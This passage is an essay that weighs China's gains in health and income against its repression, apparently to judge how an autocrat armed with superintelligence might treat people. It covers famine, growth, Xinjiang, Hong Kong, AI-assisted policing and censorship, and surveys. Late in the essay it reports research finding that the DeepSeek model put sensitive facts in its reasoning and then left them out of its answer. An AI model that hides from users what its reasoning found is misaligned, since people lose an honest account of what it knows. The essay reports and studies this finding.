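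That calculation assumes a famine toll of about 30 million. The lowest estimate shortens the period to a little over four years, and the highest lengthens it to nearly twelve. In each case, decades of ordinary poverty in a democracy killed more people than the worst famine in history. On material welfare alone, someone choosing which of the two countries to be born in would have done better to pick China for most of the years after 1949, provided they missed the famine.

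Sen also claimed that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a famine. Famines are usually cheap to prevent because they seldom affect more than a small part of the population, and a government that faces elections and press criticism has strong reasons to act. When drought struck the Indian state of Maharashtra in 1973, officials gave about five million people jobs on public works, and there was no famine. Critics cite deaths in Bihar in 1966–67 and food crises in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, when all three had elected governments. Sen's defenders can reply that these were much smaller disasters or weaker democracies, but if every failure counts as proof that a democracy wasn't functioning, the claim becomes impossible to refute. It is hard to dispute the more modest claim that elected governments have avoided famines on the scale of China's.

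Elections did much less to reduce ordinary hunger, because a child's death from diarrhoea in a village without a clinic rarely makes headlines or brings down a government, as a famine does. Sen accepted this and took it to show that people have to use their political freedom as well as have it. The Indian state of Kerala, where voters demanded schools and clinics and got them, had about the same infant mortality as China in 1979.

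China's later record weakens the case for the party as a guardian of health. When reformers broke up the communes, the cheap rural health insurance that the communes ran collapsed too. Villagers could not vote against this. In *Passage to China*, a 2004 essay in the *New York Review of Books*, Sen noted that China's lead over India in life expectancy had shrunk from 14 years in 1979 to about seven. By then, infant mortality in Kerala was roughly a third of China's.

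The party later rebuilt much of what it had lost. Public insurance now covers 95% of people, according to the Commonwealth Fund, although patients still pay more than a third of health spending themselves. China has caught up with Kerala on infant mortality, and its life expectancy is still about seven years longer than India's. It has also pulled far ahead of India in income. *The World Bank's estimates of poverty in India* reports that four in five Indians live on less than $8.30 a day, compared with about one in five people in China.

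### Where the gains came from

The same party ran both the Great Leap Forward and the economic boom without elections, so autocracy alone can't explain why the first went so badly and the second so well.

The World Bank study attributes the fall in poverty mainly to economic growth. After 1978 the government let farmers sell more of what they grew, and farm incomes rose quickly. Factories then hired people who were no longer needed on the land, and migrants sent money home. China stood out because its economy kept growing so fast for so long. Each percentage point of growth reduced poverty less than in countries such as Brazil and Indonesia, partly because inequality in China rose until about 2008.

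Its workers were also healthier and better educated than those in most poor countries, thanks largely to public spending under Mao, including on commune schools and vaccines. This made them more useful to factories in 1990. The market reforms and the earlier spending both deserve credit, but it is hard to say how much each contributed. Coercive birth limits probably also raised income per person somewhat, but the harm they did belongs in the record of repression.

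Much of the progress also came from catching up. In 2021 Martin Ravallion, a former head of research at the World Bank, asked how poor China would have been in 1980 if it had followed the path of South Korea and Taiwan since 1950. Using a very low poverty line, he estimated that 41.6% of Chinese people were poor in 1980, compared with 14.5% if China had followed that path. By this estimate, Mao's policies left roughly an extra quarter of the population in poverty. China had closed this gap by 1990, or by 2003 using a somewhat higher poverty line.

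South Korea and Taiwan were smaller, started out less poor and received a great deal of American aid, so China might not have matched them under any government. Both were also dictatorships for nearly all of those thirty years. Ravallion's comparison is therefore awkward for both sides of the argument about freedom, because it sets a disastrous autocracy against two successful ones, and elections don't explain the difference.

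The World Bank study also praises China's "effective governance", meaning that Beijing let local governments experiment, made them compete and rewarded officials who met its targets. This resembles 1958, when officials competed to please Beijing with grain. One important difference is that after 1978 the leadership had better targets, which officials could meet by letting people trade and build factories. The system was good at delivering whatever its leaders asked for, much as an intent-aligned AI would be.

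### Taiwan and South Korea after dictatorship

Ravallion's two successful autocracies, South Korea and Taiwan, later became democracies, so their histories show what happened to living standards when people gained the vote. Mass protests forced South Korea's government to accept a direct presidential election in 1987. Taiwan lifted martial law the same year and held its first direct presidential election in 1996.

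Neither South Korea nor Taiwan became poorer after democratising. South Korea's output per person grew by roughly 7% a year between 1961 and 1987, and by 5% or 6% a year over the next twenty years, despite a severe financial crisis in 1997–98. Taiwan's growth slowed too. Growth usually slows as economies catch up with the richest countries, and China's has slowed without any democratisation. The World Bank expects it to be 4.4% in 2026. South Korea and Taiwan now each produce more than twice as much per person as China, and life expectancy is above 80 in both.

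Public services reached more ordinary people in South Korea and Taiwan after their dictatorships ended. South Korea's military government introduced health insurance in 1977, at first only for workers in large companies, and the country extended it to everyone by 1989. Taiwan's old schemes covered fewer than 60% of people, while a national scheme that began in 1995 covered more than 90% within about a year. The political scientist Joseph Wong argues in *Healthy Democracies* (2004) that competition for votes pushed both governments to widen coverage. Rising incomes would have made wider coverage affordable anyway, but South Korea reached universal coverage only two years after its first free presidential vote, which fits Wong's argument.

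A defender of autocracy can still argue that the dictators pushed through land reform and kept wages down while industry grew, and that an elected government would have been too weak to do either. Two countries are too few to settle this, but in both, people who were already fairly well off gained political freedom without losing material welfare. An autocrat could also produce a country like North Korea, where, as Meng and colleagues note, a famine in the 1990s is thought to have killed two to three million people, about a tenth of the population.

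### What happens in other countries

Studies of many countries give a better idea of what usually happens than one country's record does. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson, follows 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democracies after a slump, so the growth that follows can be a recovery that would have happened anyway. The paper therefore adjusts for each country's growth in the preceding years. It also looks at countries that democratised when their neighbours did, since events next door are less likely to reflect a country's own economic prospects. It estimates that democratising raised output per person by about 20% after 25 years, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

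Other studies have found a weaker link between democracy and growth. The economist Markus Eberhardt showed in 2022 that the result shrinks when the model allows the effect to differ between countries, and depends partly on which countries are in the sample. An earlier paper for the Inter-American Development Bank used a survey of 165 experts on why each country had democratised. It found no clear effect on growth from transitions that the experts thought had nothing to do with the economy. A 2020 review of 188 studies found a positive effect overall, but only about a third as large as that of education and skills. Democracy probably helps growth a little, and there is no good evidence that it does much harm.

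Even the full 0.7 points is small compared with the differences among autocracies. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Growth often changed sharply after an autocrat died, for better or worse, but not noticeably after a democratic leader died. China after Mao fits the pattern. The living standards of someone born under an autocracy therefore depend more on who the leader is than those of someone born in a democracy.

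The evidence on health is more favourable to democracy. In a 2019 paper in *The Lancet*, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 170 countries between 1980 and 2016. Ten years after a country became democratic, life expectancy at age 15, excluding deaths from HIV, was about 3% higher than they would otherwise have expected. A teenager with 55 years ahead of them would gain over a year and a half. The benefits were greatest for conditions such as heart disease, which need reliable long-term care and attract little foreign aid. For several of these, a country's experience of democracy explained more of the change in death rates than its income did. A later study in the *BMJ* found that health coverage in 17 countries that had become more autocratic since 2000 fell behind that of similar countries. These studies are observational, so something else, such as a more competent civil service, might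 have improved both politics and health.

Autocracies may also overstate their economic growth. Luis Martínez's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022) compared reported growth with satellite measurements of countries' brightness at night. Autocracies reported more growth for the same increase in light, and Martínez estimated that they overstated growth by about 35%. If that applied to China throughout the period since 1978, its true growth would have been about 6.1% a year instead of 8.2%, and output per person would have risen twelvefold instead of twenty-sevenfold.

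Martínez's estimate may well not apply to China, because it is an average for many regimes between 1992 and 2013. Another team of economists used satellite data and concluded that China's growth might have been understated. But Chen, Chen, Hsieh and Song (2019) used Chinese tax records and other data to estimate that growth was exaggerated by about 1.7 percentage points a year between 2008 and 2016. Even a twelvefold increase in four decades would be one of the fastest on record, and death rates would still have fallen.

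### People whom growth does not need

Most of the Chinese who escaped poverty worked their way out of it. In the World Bank study's breakdown of the fall in rural poverty by source of income, earnings from work made the largest contribution between 1988 and 2007. The party had to allow markets, build roads and keep order, but it didn't have to give most people money. If machines did all the work, people could no longer escape poverty this way. They would also lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed as workers, which is the loss Kulveit and colleagues worry about. China's boom doesn't show how the party would behave if people lacked that power.

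China's help for people who add little to the economy is the best evidence in its record that the party would look after people it didn't need. After 2013, when rural poverty by China's own line had fallen below 10%, wages did little for the households that were still poor, and money from relatives and the government mattered more. Officials sought out poor families in remote villages and helped them, though the economy could easily have grown without this help. At the end of 2025, about 39 million people were receiving a minimum living allowance. But Xi had also staked his reputation on ending extreme poverty by 2020, which gave him another reason to help the poor.

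China's treatment of old people in the countryside is less encouraging. In 2025 the minimum basic pension for rural residents, and for city residents without a work pension, was 143 yuan (about $20) a month, while the average rural resident spent nearly 1,700 yuan. Some regions pay more, and many old people have land or children to support them. Roughly 180 million people draw this pension, so paying each of them another 500 yuan a month would cost about 1.1 trillion yuan a year, less than 0.8% of national output. The government could have afforded this for years, but it has chosen small annual increases, in keeping with Xi's warnings about welfarism.

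In 1995, when Taiwan's output per person was about $13,000, close to China's in 2025, it began paying elderly farmers an allowance worth about $110 a month. A dollar then bought roughly twice as much as it does now. Parties competing for rural votes repeatedly raised the allowance. Taiwan had far fewer elderly farmers relative to its population, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, Taiwan's elderly farmers were no more productive than China's, and they received more because they could vote.

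During the Great Leap famine, the state tried to leave rural workers enough food to keep them productive. The old and the very young died at the highest rates, but this happens in most famines, so the policy may not have been the cause. In an automated economy, everyone would be as unnecessary to production as the old and the very young were then.

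## What China's record shows about repression

Life expectancy in China has risen by 35 years under the Communist Party, which has never let people vote on whether it should keep governing. Citizens vote directly only for village committees and the two lowest levels of local congress, where officials usually decide who can stand. Each congress chooses the one above it. The National People's Congress, at the top, gave Xi Jinping a third term as president in March 2023 by 2,952 votes to none.

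### Limits that apply to everyone

All trade unions in China must belong to a federation that the party controls. In 2018, Marxist students from Peking University and other leading universities went to Shenzhen to support factory workers who wanted a union of their own. Police detained about 50 workers and supporters in a single raid.

The government blocks Google, Wikipedia and many foreign news sites, and Chinese platforms have to delete whatever regulators object to. For a time, though, censors left much criticism alone. In 2011 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites before censors could delete them, then checked which ones disappeared. Harsh criticism of officials was about as likely to survive as praise. Censors mostly deleted posts that might bring people onto the streets, including posts that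 supported the government.

China in 2011 therefore partly resembled the light-touch autocracy, in which people may complain but may not organise. That tolerance of complaint didn't last. In 2013 the country's top court ruled that a person could go to prison for a false and defamatory post if other users shared it 500 times, and censors later removed even pictures comparing Xi to Winnie-the-Pooh.

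From 1980 the state also limited how many children people could have. Most urban couples could have one child, and many rural couples could have a second if the first was a girl. Officials enforced the limits with fines, dismissals and, in many places, forced abortions and sterilisations. In 1983, the harshest year, doctors carried out about 21 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions, though the statistics don't separate voluntary operations from forced ones. The state raised the limit to two children for everyone in 2016 and to three in 2021, when it also scrapped the fines.

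The government says birth limits prevented 400 million births. Demographers such as Wang Feng think this figure is far too high, because the average number of births per woman had already fallen from nearly six to under three during the 1970s, when officials were also pressing couples to have fewer children. Most of the people who lived under the limits belonged to the Han majority.

### Xinjiang

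China has treated the Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in the north-western region of Xinjiang most harshly. Uyghurs numbered 11.6 million in 2020, or about 0.8% of China's population. In August 2022 the UN human rights office published an assessment based on documents, satellite images and interviews with 40 people. The office concluded that China had committed serious human rights violations in the region, and that its detention of Uyghurs and others might amount to crimes against humanity.

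From 2017, police sent people to what the government called vocational education and training centres. Former inmates told the UN office that they had no lawyer, could not leave and did not know how long they would stay. Most spent between two and 18 months inside. A leaked list of 311 inmates from one district gives the reasons for sending them there, including having too many children, wearing a veil or a beard, and applying for a passport but not leaving the country. Some former inmates said officials had told them only that there was a quota to fill.

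China has never published the number of people it detained, and the UN office said it could not confirm any total. Outsiders have tried to work it out from other evidence. BuzzFeed News' *China Can Lock Up A Million Muslims In Xinjiang At Once* (2021) calculated the floor area of 347 compounds from satellite images. The Financial Times' *How China is breaking apart a people and its culture* (2026) used satellite images, government documents and witnesses. Chinese Human Rights Defenders (2026), a network of campaigners, keeps records of individual prisoners.

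| What the figure measures | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| People in the camps at their height | Tens of thousands to over a million | Range of estimates that a UN committee noted in 2018 |
| Share of minority adults in detention in some counties, 2017–18 | 10–20% | Researchers using local documents |
| Space in prisons and camps, 2021 | Over 1 million | BuzzFeed News |
| Space in prisons and camps, 2026 | About 627,000 | Financial Times |
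| People prosecuted in Xinjiang, 2017–22 | Over 578,000 | Uyghur Human Rights Project, from official data |
| Average sentence for Uyghurs and Kazakhs | 15 years, over twice the national average | Chinese Human Rights Defenders |

The two estimates measure detention space, not the number of people held, and their methods may differ too much to show that the system shrank by a third. The prosecutions include ordinary crimes and Han defendants. Still, 627,000 places would be enough to hold about 2.4% of Xinjiang's population, while American prisons and jails hold a little over 0.5% of Americans.

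Births fell sharply over the same period. Xinjiang's birth rate dropped from 15.9 per thousand people in 2017 to 8.1 in 2019. In 2018 its doctors sterilised 243 people per 100,000, compared with 32 in China as a whole. The government attributes the fall to urbanisation and to a 2017 rule that gave all ethnic groups the same birth limits, and it notes that the Uyghur population grew by 1.6 million between the 2010 and 2020 censuses. But the population could have grown over the decade even if births collapsed in its last three years. The UN office thought coercion had probably contributed to the fall. A few women described forced abortions or the forced fitting of IUDs (contraceptive coils), and the office found their accounts credible.

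China rejected the whole assessment. Its spokesperson Liu Yuyin said that it "smears and slanders China" and relied on lies from hostile forces, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2022). The government describes the centres as schools and says that every trainee had graduated by the end of 2019. In its 131-page reply, it said that "living a happy life is the primary human right", as Macau Daily Times' *Human rights* reported. In December 2025 a foreign ministry spokesperson again said that local people "now live a better life", according to Chinese Human Rights Defenders. Both statements respond to a complaint about political freedom with a claim about material welfare, but people in Xinjiang could have higher incomes than in 2016 and still have relatives in prison for praying.

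Many camps have closed, according to the summary of the Financial Times investigation in the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *The Uyghur Reader*, but long prison sentences, boarding schools and surveillance continue. Human Rights Watch's *China Decade of Impunity for Crimes Against Uyghurs* (2026) reports continuing mass detention and limits on travel and on contact with people abroad. Most of these findings come from campaigners, and the government restricts the access others would need to check them. This secrecy also hurts families. Yalkun Uluyol, who researches abuses in Xinjiang, has not heard from his father since 2018, according to SBS's *Satellite imagery reveals 'one of the largest detention campaigns since WWII'*.

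### Tibet, Hong Kong and the party's critics

In Tibet, people can go to prison for sharing pictures of the Dalai Lama, their exiled religious leader. UN experts said in 2023 that about a million Tibetan children were living in state boarding schools that teach almost entirely in Mandarin. The Chinese government says the schools are voluntary and serve families scattered across a vast plateau. More than 150 Tibetans have set themselves on fire in protest since 2009. The International Campaign for Tibet notes that in June 2020 over 50 independent UN experts called for a permanent monitor of human rights in China, citing urgent events in Tibet, Xinjiang and Hong Kong.

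Hong Kong had an independent press and a legislature with a real opposition until Beijing imposed a national security law in June 2020, after a year of huge protests. By mid-2025 police had arrested more than 320 people on national security grounds and courts had convicted about 165. Those convicted included 45 politicians and activists who had organised or stood in an unofficial primary election in which some 600,000 people voted. Jimmy Lai, who owned the city's most outspoken newspaper, received a 20-year prison sentence in February 2026, at age 78.

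Hong Kong's people are among the longest-lived in the world, at about 85 years on average, and produce over $50,000 a head. They lost most of their political freedom within a few years without becoming poor or sick, so the two scores can clearly move apart. (More than 150,000 of them have since moved to Britain, which suggests that some would pay a good deal to get the freedom back.)

In the rest of China, the party has targeted people who use its laws to challenge it. In July 2015 police detained or questioned about 300 lawyers and activists. The legal scholar Xu Zhiyong, who had campaigned for officials to disclose their wealth, attended a private gathering of activists in 2019 and received a 14-year sentence for subversion in 2023.

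### What repression costs materially

Outside Hong Kong, repression has often made people poorer and sicker. Someone serving 15 years in prison earns nothing for their family, and the UN human rights office judged allegations of torture and forced medical treatment in Xinjiang's camps to be credible. Forced sterilisation injures people as well as taking away their liberty. Such harms should count in both the material welfare and political freedom scores.

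Forced labour is harder to record, because a programme can raise people's incomes and coerce them at once. China moves rural people into factory jobs as part of its campaign against poverty, and by the government's count it arranged an average of more than 2.7 million such moves a year in Xinjiang between 2014 and 2019. One county's plan acknowledged that many rural people didn't want to leave home, and it set up a points system under which officials penalised people for reluctance to train or take work. Few could safely say no, because refusing the government could lead to a camp. A farmer who gives in may well earn more at the factory, and the statistics would then show another household escaping poverty. But the farmer's decision to take the job isn't good evidence that it makes them better off, as it would be for an ordinary migrant who was free to refuse.

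*Four Years After Landmark UN Assessment, Uyghur Forced Labour Persists* (2026), a statement by human rights groups, says that forced labour among Uyghurs has intensified since 2022. That year, a UN expert said that some of it might amount to enslavement, a crime against humanity, and called for further analysis. Anti-Slavery International's *State-Imposed Forced Labour and Crimes Against Humanity in the Uyghur Region* (2026) concluded that it does. The United States, which calls China's treatment of the Uyghurs genocide, barred imports from another 43 companies in July 2026, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project.

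Silencing people can also hurt those who are never jailed. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in a private chat about patients with a disease that looked like SARS. Four days later police made him sign a statement that he had spread rumours. Until 20 January, officials said there was no clear evidence that the disease passed between people. They locked down the city on 23 January, and Li died of Covid-19 two weeks later.

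Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated in *Nature* that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February 2020 if it had acted one week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had acted three weeks earlier. Censorship did not cause all of that delay. Health officials already knew about the outbreak when police summoned Li, and democracies with free newspapers also wasted weeks that winter. But the most important evidence was that nurses were falling ill, and doctors are less likely to report that when they have just watched a colleague get into trouble.

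### Whether controls loosened as the party grew stronger

Scott Alexander expects a secure ruler to close the camps because he would no longer fear revolt. The Chinese Communist Party has grown much richer and stronger since the 1980s, so its history is a rough test of that prediction.

After Mao's death in 1976 the party gave up his mass campaigns, and over the next decade people gained much everyday liberty. They also pushed for political freedom, and in June 1989 the army killed hundreds of people in Beijing, possibly thousands. Restrictions on private life soon eased again. By the early 2000s most people could choose their own job, look for work in another city and read newspapers that exposed corrupt local officials. In 2003, after reporters revealed that Sun Zhigang, a young designer, had died from a beating in custody, the government abolished the rules that had let police lock up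 migrants without papers. But the party kept its hold on politics, and in 1999 it banned the spiritual movement Falun Gong and sent many thousands of its followers to labour camps.

So far this fits Alexander's view reasonably well, since the party interfered less with people who posed no threat as it grew stronger. But controls tightened after Xi took over in 2012, when China was producing roughly seven times as much per person as in 1989. The arrests of lawyers, the Xinjiang camps and the Hong Kong law all followed. The American organisation Freedom House, which scores countries out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties, gave China 15 in 2017 and 9 in 2025. The government did loosen some controls, abolishing its old system of labour camps in 2013 and relaxing birth limits. The Dui Hua Foundation, which campaigns for Chinese prisoners, estimates that executions had also fallen,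 from about 12,000 in 2002 to 2,400 in 2013.

Fear of violence played a part in the repression in Xinjiang. Attackers killed 31 people at a railway station in Kunming in March 2014 and 39 at a market in Urumqi that May, and the government blamed Uyghur separatists for both attacks. In September 2022 China said Xinjiang had been free of terrorism for more than five years, according to RTHK's *China dismisses UN's report on Xinjiang as 'lies'* (2022). By that account, the attacks had stopped by about April 2017, when police began filling the camps.

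The government would say that the camps stopped the attacks. Yet it did not change course after five years without them. Human Rights Watch's *China Unrelenting Crimes Against Humanity Targeting Uyghurs* (2023) reports that Xi said in August 2023 that the region's counterterrorism policies would continue. A government that credits its controls for preventing attacks has a reason to keep them, however long the region stays peaceful.

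### Cheaper policing

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether fear of unrest makes the Chinese state buy AI. They matched reports of local protests, demands and threats with police contracts for facial-recognition software. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), police purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Places with more unrest might differ in other ways, so they also estimated the effect using only unrest that the weather could explain. A thunderstorm can keep people at home on a day when protests are breaking out elsewhere, but it shouldn't otherwise affect how much software the police buy. This method gave a larger effect, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

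The software seems to reduce protest. Weather that usually favours protest led to fewer protests where police already had more of the software. An extra standard deviation of software reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, though the margin of error runs from almost nothing to about a half. Adding high-resolution cameras brought the reduction to at least half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI that other government departments had bought. Beraja and colleagues caution that China's stability does not yet rest mainly on AI.

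Fear does lead the government to buy tools of control, as Alexander's argument requires. But the police keep the software after the protests end, and it changes how they work. A year after buying it, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. The state was already becoming a little less dependent on human enforcers. Within two years of winning their first contract from police in a restive area, the software companies had also produced about 49% more software, including software for ordinary commercial customers.

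More recent evidence shows that language models can extend censorship. Censors used to depend on lists of banned words and on human readers, who miss hints and cost money. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked set of 133,000 examples for teaching a language model to flag sensitive posts. The examples included a complaint about corrupt police and a lament about country towns with only old people and children left, neither of which called for a protest. Peiran Qiu, Siyi Zhou and Emilio Ferrara found that the Chinese model DeepSeek often included sensitive facts in its reasoning and then left them out of its answer.

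Surveillance is changing as well. The American research group C4ADS (2026) describes data centres in the Uyghur region that store and process people's biometric data, messages and patterns of behaviour. It says the system still requires compatibility with American technology. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who wanted ChatGPT's help planning a system to check Uyghurs' travel bookings against police records.

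Better surveillance may also make a government less generous. The political scientist Xu Xu studied the Golden Shield, a police database project that began around 2000. Counties that adopted more of it arrested more activists and spent less on public services. He argues that a government has to keep everybody fairly content if it can't identify its enemies, but only needs to arrest them if it can. An autocrat with superintelligence would know who opposed him, so on Xu's account he would have less reason to spend money on everyone else.

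### Rulers who were never safe

Alexander's defenders can reply that China's record doesn't test his claim, because the party has never been as safe as a ruler with obedient superintelligence would be. Its leaders have studied the Soviet collapse closely. A 2013 party circular, known as Document No. 9, described constitutional democracy, civil society and a free press as threats to party rule. In November 2022, crowds in many cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against Covid restrictions, and the government dropped most of them within weeks.

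The records of earlier dictators don't settle whether a secure autocrat would still repress people either. Mao faced no organised opposition in 1957, yet the party branded more than half a million people as "rightists" after inviting them to criticise it. Stalin had nearly 700,000 people shot in 1937 and 1938, after he had already beaten his rivals. But both men feared their own colleagues, and an army of loyal machines would remove that fear too.

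The record can't refute the claim, but it shows that the party represses people for reasons besides fear. From 2016, more than a million officials paired up with families in Xinjiang and stayed in their homes, for at least five days every two months by 2018. Some hosts told the UN office that they could not pray or speak their own language during the visits. The programme makes more sense as an attempt to change how people live than as a way to find bombers. A 2026 law on ethnic unity writes much of that aim into national legislation, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project. A ruler who wants everyone to share one culture would still want it after all resistance had ended.

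Conformity would also be much easier for him to enforce. Those home visits tied up a large share of the region's officials, and no government could have kept them up across the whole country. AI could watch every household in China all the time at little cost. If Alexander is right that slight goodwill would be enough for an autocrat to make everyone rich, a slight preference for conformity would also be enough for him to impose it on everyone. Superintelligence would reduce both his need to repress people and the difficulty of doing it, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

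The ruler's safety might depend on surveillance. The drones that keep order in OscarD's more relaxed autocracy would have to track everybody's location. People in such a state might joke freely about the ruler but never have a private conversation.

### Weighing a minority's suffering

There are about 120 other people in China for every Uyghur. If someone simply adds up welfare, a gain for everyone else outweighs the persecution of the Uyghurs unless each Uyghur loses more than 120 times what each other person gains. For example, if the party's rule gave everyone else one extra year of good life but took 80 years from every Uyghur, total welfare would still be higher.

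Weighing China's growth against its persecution is relevant only to someone who has to accept or reject the party's whole record. The growth can't justify the persecution because it didn't depend on the camps, most of which opened after the great fall in poverty. But choosing between possible futures is more like choosing between whole records, which is why the comparison keeps coming up.

OscarD goes further and argues that persecution in this century would hardly affect the value of a future containing trillions of people. He is right if the number of victims stays in the millions. But by the same arithmetic, the party's greatest achievement, the escape of 800 million people from poverty, is negligible too, since they would be less than a thousandth of that population. The camps and the fall in poverty would then matter mainly as evidence of how the party would treat the people of the future.

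The persecution looks more important when treated as evidence of how the party might behave in future. OscarD assumes that the victims would be a fixed group whose share shrinks as humanity grows, but a government can always find new kinds of people to object to. If the party kept mistreating the same share of people, 0.8% of a trillion would be 8 billion, roughly the number of people alive in 2026. He expects most people in that future to be culturally Han Chinese, but that wouldn't necessarily protect them. Most followers of Falun Gong were Han, and so were the Marxist students and most of the women whom officials sterilised in 1983.

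Joseph Chu, in his comment on OscarD's essay, pointed out that minorities who fit in often do well, and some get extra marks in the university entrance exam. If the party objects to difference rather than ancestry, the persecution might end once everyone had conformed. But it would end only because people had lost their language and religion. Conforming has not always kept people safe, either. Tashpolat Tiyip, a Uyghur geographer and party member, was president of Xinjiang University when he disappeared into custody in 2017.

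Someone who gives extra weight to the worst off will judge the party more harshly than someone who weighs everyone's gains and losses equally. If a loss to a persecuted person counts ten times as much as a gain to a comfortable one, each Uyghur's loss needs to be only about 12 times each other person's gain to cancel the total gain. Fifteen years in prison for each Uyghur would then outweigh one extra year of good life for everyone else. In a future with trillions of people, though, even a weight of a thousand would make little difference if there were only a few million victims. How many people a secure ruler would choose to persecute therefore matters more than the exact weight, and China's record gives no upper limit for that number.

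## What people under autocracy report and what they would trade for elections

Most people in China have never been inside a camp or a political prison, but they have no say in who governs them. If that makes their lives worse, it might show in surveys of how satisfied they are.

### Life satisfaction with and without the vote

In *China's life satisfaction, 1990–2010* (2012), the economist Richard Easterlin and three co-authors combined several series of surveys. In the longest series, people rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10. The average fell from about 7.3 in 1990 to 6.5 by 2001 and had recovered only to 6.8 by 2007, although consumption per person roughly quadrupled over the two decades. Satisfaction fell most among the poor. In 1990, about two-thirds of both the richest third and the poorest third reported high satisfaction. Twenty years later, about 71% of the richest third did,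 but only about 42% of the poorest.

China had no free elections at the start or the end of this period, so the lack of them can't explain the fall in life satisfaction. Easterlin and his co-authors attribute it mainly to lost security. State companies laid off tens of millions of workers, who often lost their housing, clinic and pension along with the job. Life satisfaction in Eastern Europe also dropped after communism ended, then recovered. People there were gaining the vote, but political freedom evidently didn't make up for losing a secure job.

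The *World Happiness Report 2025* uses Gallup surveys in which people rate their lives from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best). China averaged about 5.9 in 2022–24, up from about 4.6 in 2006, and ranked 68th of 147 countries. Taiwan averaged about 6.7. South Korea averaged only 6.0, though its people can vote and are more than twice as rich as people in China.

The United Arab Emirates may be the closest example of a comfortable autocracy in these figures. It has hereditary rulers and bans political parties, and its people scored just under 6.8, slightly higher than Americans. But nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, most of whom came for work and can go home if they dislike it, an option no one would have under an autocrat who ruled the whole world.

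Hong Kong lost most of its political freedom after June 2020, but its happiness score was about 5.5 in both 2017–19 and 2022–24. The earlier period includes a year of violent unrest, which may have lowered the score, and many of the unhappiest people have since moved to Britain. Even so, if the loss of political freedom had ruined most people's daily lives, the score would probably have dropped visibly.

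People who feel free tend to be more satisfied with their lives. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart and colleagues found in 2008 that happiness had risen in 45 of 52 countries since 1981, and that it rose most where people increasingly felt they had free choice and control over their lives. In the happiness reports, a country where 90% of people are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives scores about a quarter of a point higher on the ladder than one where 70% are, other things being equal. Some of this link may come from happiness affecting how free people feel, because people who are enjoying life probably feel freer.

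About nine in ten people in China say they are satisfied with their freedom to choose, a larger share than in the United States. The survey question seems to measure everyday liberty, such as the choice of a job or a spouse, and perhaps also whether people can afford to use it. An autocracy that interferes little in daily life could score very high without ever holding an election.

The evidence that having a say in government makes people happier is weaker. In 2000, the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer compared more than 6,000 residents of Switzerland, whose cantons differ in how easily citizens can force a referendum. People were happier in cantons with stronger referendum rights, and the difference was larger for Swiss citizens than for foreigners, who lived under the same policies but couldn't vote on them. That would suggest people enjoy taking part as well as getting better government.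 But later researchers found no reliable effect of these rights once they allowed for cultural differences between the French-, German- and Italian-speaking cantons.

### Approval of the party and what people conceal

The party does even better in surveys about the government itself. Researchers at Harvard's Ash Center interviewed more than 31,000 people in China face to face between 2003 and 2016. The share satisfied with the central government rose from 86% to 93%. Satisfaction with township governments, the lowest level, started well below that but rose faster, from 44% to 70%. People in poorer inland regions were especially likely to report growing satisfaction, as one would expect if they judged the government by roads, clinics and incomes.

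The low marks for townships show that people were willing to criticise some officials to an interviewer. But complaining about the local government is fairly safe in China, and the central government often does it too. Complaining about the party's leaders is more dangerous, and someone who has read about the arrests of lawyers and students may tell an interviewer that everything is fine. Stating a view one doesn't hold, out of fear or prudence, is called preference falsification.

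Researchers can get round some of this fear with a list experiment. They split people at random into two groups. The first group sees, say, three harmless statements, and each person reports how many they agree with, without saying which. The second group sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the Communist Party". If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.4, then about 60% of people must agree with the sensitive one. Nobody can tell from an answer of "two" what that person thinks of the party. (An answer of "none" does give the person away, so the harmless statements have to be ones that few people would all reject.)

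Political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick compared direct questions with list experiments in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). When asked directly, more than 90% of people said they supported the Chinese Communist Party. In the list experiments, support was between 50% and 70%, a gap of at least 20 percentage points and perhaps more than 40. The results also suggested that fear of repression keeps about 40% of people from joining anti-government protests. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg had found gaps of about 25 points in an earlier online survey.

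Carter and her co-authors regard even the lower figures as an upper limit, since some people will not trust the method to protect them. But the figures may also be too low, because counting statements is harder than answering yes or no, and people may undercount when the list gets longer. When Timothy Frye and colleagues used list experiments to measure Vladimir Putin's popularity in Russia, extra tests suggested that the method itself had lowered the estimates. The same effect may explain some of the Chinese gap.

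If true support is 60%, most Chinese people are content with the party, and it has more support than many elected governments. But the other 40% would be more than 400 million adults, which is more than the population of the United States. A ruler who cited a 93% approval rating as proof of his subjects' consent would be wrongly counting most of those adults as consenting.

Life satisfaction is probably easier to report honestly, because rating your life four out of ten doesn't accuse anyone. But a Uyghur whose brother is in prison has good reason to tell a stranger that life is excellent. National averages would hardly change if everyone in that position told the truth.

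### Beijing students and the uncensored internet

People may also answer sincerely but with little idea of what they are missing. Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), an experiment with about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities. They gave some students free software that bypassed China's internet controls, and followed them for 18 months.

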